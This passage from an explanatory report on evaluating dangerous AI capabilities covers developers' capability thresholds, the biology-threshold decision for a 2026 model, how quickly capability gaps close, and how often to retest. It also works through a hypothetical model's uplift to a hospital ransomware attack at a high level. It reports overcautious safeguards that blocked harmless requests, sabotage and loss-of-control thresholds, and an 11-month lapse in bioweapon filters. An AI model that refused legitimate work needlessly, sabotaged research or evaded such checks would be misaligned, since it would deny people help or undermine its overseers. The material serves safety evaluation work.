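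The opposite mistake is to treat one trial with novices and older models as proof of safety. Rodriguez and colleagues recall that some readers took its result as confirmation that the need for hands-on knowledge is a strong barrier, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. The transcripts partly support both explanations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case, partly because better tools and more practised users could change it.

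The trial is still good evidence that the danger was lower than many people had believed. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. Righetti reports that several people lowered their risk estimates as a result. But Righetti also thinks such trials may underestimate what AI can do in practice, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and outside developers need time to build better tools around it.

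Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the danger by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only their judgement, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. A doubling would still be very serious when the possible harm is a pandemic.

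Trials like this are also slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were still working.

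## Deciding, and testing again as gaps close

After all these steps, an assessor usually has mixed findings. In biology, for example, models outscore most virologists on written questions, yet the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained little from using them. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and with what restrictions. Leading developers prepare for this decision by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said stronger precautions apply.

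### Why each danger has its own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, is for new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Of the other two thresholds, one covers models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the other covers models that greatly speed up research, including research on AI.

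OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, which OpenAI applies separately to fields such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate tiers for manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise has separate Critical Capability Levels for different fields.

A general score can miss a dangerous strength or exaggerate one, so a single threshold for overall ability would let some dangerous models through and restrict some harmless ones.

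Anthropic's definition of CB-2 is an example of a threshold that follows a threat path. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets such a team do everything from designing the weapon to deploying it, when they would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Because the definition covers the whole path, one serious gap can keep a model below the threshold, however good it is at the other steps. But the team's own skills count too, so a gap that a recent PhD could fill does not keep the model below the threshold.

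Separate thresholds help only with dangers that someone has listed. None of Anthropic's four covers cyberattacks, the best-known strength of its Mythos models, although the company does restrict help with hacking. Overall ability can also still affect which models get analysed. Anthropic promises an extra risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it judged this by general scores, a model that had improved only in biology might not get the extra analysis.

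### How three developers' rules compare

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards required at each capability level. The company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The current policy does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks the field is changing too fast. The company's experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether its assessment is adequate.

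OpenAI also combines test results with expert opinion, and a group of its leaders recommends safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning" tests, followed by a broader analysis of the model's abilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The same is largely true of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic requires an outside review in one case, when a report covers a model past its AI research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

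The companies differ more in the safety margin they keep. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI has acted without confirming that a model had reached one. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development.

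Anthropic once aimed for tests that would leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, it acknowledged that its methods could not predict this with confidence. It considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its sabotage analysis.

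Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. OpenAI's deadlines depend on a model's stage of development, since the company must identify a High ability before release and a Critical one even earlier. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests work only if the company repeats them often enough to catch a model approaching a critical level.

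More frequent testing is not always better. In 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six because it thought that rushed elicitation would lower the quality of the tests. That is a fair concern, but a longer interval also gives gaps in a system's abilities more time to close unnoticed.

### The decision on Mythos 5.2

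On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In biology, Anthropic already treated the previous version as past CB-1, so it had to decide whether the new model had reached CB-2, and it concluded that the model had not.

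*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the first scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the second 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the estimate was 8.4 days.

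So the model gave a lot of help, nearly 80% more than Opus by this measure, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

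The decision seems right on this evidence. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, and much of what such a specialist contributes is judgement. A team that already had a specialist could supply the judgement the model lacks and might become considerably more dangerous with the model's help, but CB-2 is not designed to measure that.

The teams reported serious practical problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than from the model. Better software could fix those problems and close part of the gap without any new training.

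Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had made the difference, but wanted to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. Mowshowitz also expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, causing a sudden jump in ability, and was "not convinced" that these methods would detect the jump in advance.

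A feasibility score rises only after a model has closed the gap. Testers could get earlier warning by giving some teams a short list of the details that matter, much as LabBench gave its agents one-sentence hints. If the list raised a report's feasibility from 3 to 7, the model would be close to the threshold. A score that stayed at 3 would mean the model lacked more than those details.

Outsiders had raised other concerns about the same decision for Mythos 5.1, the previous version. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* agrees that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but notes that the assessment may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources in an automated test of designing RNA sequences. The model was allowed a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50.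 Anthropic had let third parties examine the model for other risks but reported no such check for chemical and biological risks.

Anthropic's confidence had been falling. In June, the company described the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and in September it again acknowledged some uncertainty in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

### How quickly a gap can stop protecting

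ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players must work out by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of it and leading models scored under 1%. An assessor could reasonably have recorded this kind of exploration as a gap in the models' abilities. By November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The last 30 points came from changing the setup around the model, which a determined attacker can also do.

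The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, remained difficult for somewhat longer. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The revision makes the scores hard to compare exactly, but is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

Neither benchmark measures a hazardous ability, and people still disagree about how long AI abilities in general will stay uneven. But an assessor who relies on a particular gap should not assume that it will last a year.

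Scores can also stay low while the ability behind them improves steadily. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a model whose ability is well below a task's difficulty fails almost every time, so early progress hardly shows. Suppose the weak step in the earlier five-step example rises along such a curve from 1% to 70% in eight months, while the other four steps stay at 95%. The assessor also tracks the average of 20 abilities, including this one, and the other 19 still average 75% throughout.

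| Month | Weak step | Average of 20 abilities | Chance of completing the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 71.3% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 71.4% | 3% |
| 4 | 13% | 71.9% | 11% |
| 6 | 38% | 73.1% | 31% |
| 8 | 70% | 74.8% | 57% |

The average rises by three and a half points, while the chance of completing the path rises about seventyfold. The weak step's success rate makes up only a twentieth of the average, but the chance of completing the path is proportional to it.

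Attackers' choices can make the jump larger. Criminals who would ignore a method that works 1% of the time may adopt one that works 30% of the time. Both the number of attackers and their chance of success would then rise in Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm.

An assessor who tested again after three months would have seen the success rate on the weak step rise only from 1% to 7%, which still looks like a failure. But the odds, meaning successes per failure, would have risen more than sevenfold. Tracking the odds on each essential step gives an earlier warning than tracking the average.

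### How often to test again

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the estimate as about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

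Anthropic's policy gives an example of what a doubled rate of growth would mean. If a model's "effective scale", which combines computing power and better methods, normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one year, an 81-fold increase. The sixfold margin that Anthropic once aimed for would last almost ten months at the normal rate but less than five at the doubled rate, so a developer that tested every six months could use up the whole margin between tests.

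If the pace of progress had doubled, a developer would have to halve the interval between tests to allow no more progress between them than before. An interval of three to six months would become six weeks to three months, or one to two months if the pace had tripled. Anthropic already releases public models about that often, and it tests each one. Only ten weeks separated Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5.2. A long interval is more dangerous for models that a company uses internally, and for old models that new tools make more capable.

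METR's estimate may not apply to every gap. Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 because of its scientific judgement, which is hard to specify and to score, so that gap may be closing more slowly. An assessor should set the interval between tests by how fast the particular gap is closing, and use the general rate only when there is no better estimate.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this is compatible with Anthropic's view, which it called uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz, who had agreed with Anthropic about biology, disagreed with it about this.

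At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause gives testers more time before the public gets a new model, but it does not by itself delay the models that a company uses internally.

### The cost of a wrong decision

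Needless restriction deprives people of useful help. Anthropic acknowledged that the cautious safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes caught harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept blocking sensitive subjects such as virology and toxicology. People whose harmless questions were blocked before the change presumably lost help for little gain in safety.

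Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. The argument is plausible, but it is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models.

A late warning can be much worse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse in safeguards that lasted 11 months. When Anthropic reported the lapse in August, it also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A decision to release a model with a dangerous strength assumes that its safeguards are switched on, so someone has to keep checking them as well as the model's abilities.

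A simple rule brings the two costs together. Let p be the chance that a model really has the dangerous ability, C the cost of restricting a harmless model, and L the loss from failing to restrict a dangerous one. Restriction is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, a developer should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1%. If it would be only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. So two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether to restrict the model if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

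Nobody can measure L for a pandemic, so the rule is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement. It also allows only full restriction or none, whereas a developer can block one subject, which lowers C, and loosen the block later. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so it needs to be more certain before releasing them.

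### A worked judgement

The developer of Lark, an invented model, has asked an assessor whether to release it. Users find Lark brilliant at programming but hopeless at planning a holiday, and its general capability score is average for its generation.

The harm is that criminals break into a hospital group's network and lock its patient records for ransom. To succeed, the attackers must complete all four steps of the threat path: get in, reach the important computers, avoid the security team, and lock both the records and the backups.

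The assessor charts Lark's profile and finds a peak in programming and a gap in planning. None of the tests covers hacking, so the assessor marks that ability as unknown rather than average. Lark's average general score makes an unusually strong hacking ability less likely but does not rule it out. But the developer trained Lark on thousands of exercises in repairing software flaws, so the assessor expects Lark to be strong at hacking and tests for it.

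The testers use a version of Lark that does not refuse, with good tools, a large computing budget and many attempts at each step. They also measure how well professional security testers, standing in for experienced criminals, do the same steps without AI. The last column assumes that each step goes to whoever does it better, and the last row assumes that the steps are independent.

| Step | Lark alone | Professional alone | Best combination |
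|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Reaching the important computers | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Avoiding the security team | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Locking the records and backups | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| **Whole path** | **6%** | **4%** | **34%** |

Handing work back and forth between a person and Lark might make the combination less effective, so the assessor runs a trial on a practice network with active defenders. Among professionals, 7 of the 20 with Lark complete the attack, compared with 1 of the 20 without it. If Lark made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The trial is too small to measure the effect precisely, but its results are consistent with the table. None of the 20 novices with Lark succeeds, though their true success rate could be as high as 14%.

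A model crosses the first of the developer's two relevant thresholds if it at least doubles an experienced criminal's chance of success. The assessor puts the probability that Lark does this at 90%. The developer considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless restriction, so it restricts a model if this probability is above 10%. It therefore releases Lark to the public with hacking help blocked, and gives the full version only to security teams whose identity it has checked. These results don't justify restricting Lark's help with other subjects.

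A model crosses the second threshold, which is for attacks without human help, if it completes the whole path at least 20% of the time. Lark is below the threshold at 6%, almost entirely because it usually fails to avoid the security team. But its last three monthly versions succeeded at that step 4%, 6% and 10% of the time, so the odds of success have been growing by about 60% a month. If that continues, Lark will succeed at the step about 35% of the time in a little over three months, which would be enough to cross the threshold.

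Testing every six months would miss this. The assessor tells the developer to repeat the test every month, and whenever Lark gets a new version or new tools. The developer should have stricter safeguards ready by the time Lark avoids the security team in a quarter of its attempts. On the current trend, that will happen in just over two months.
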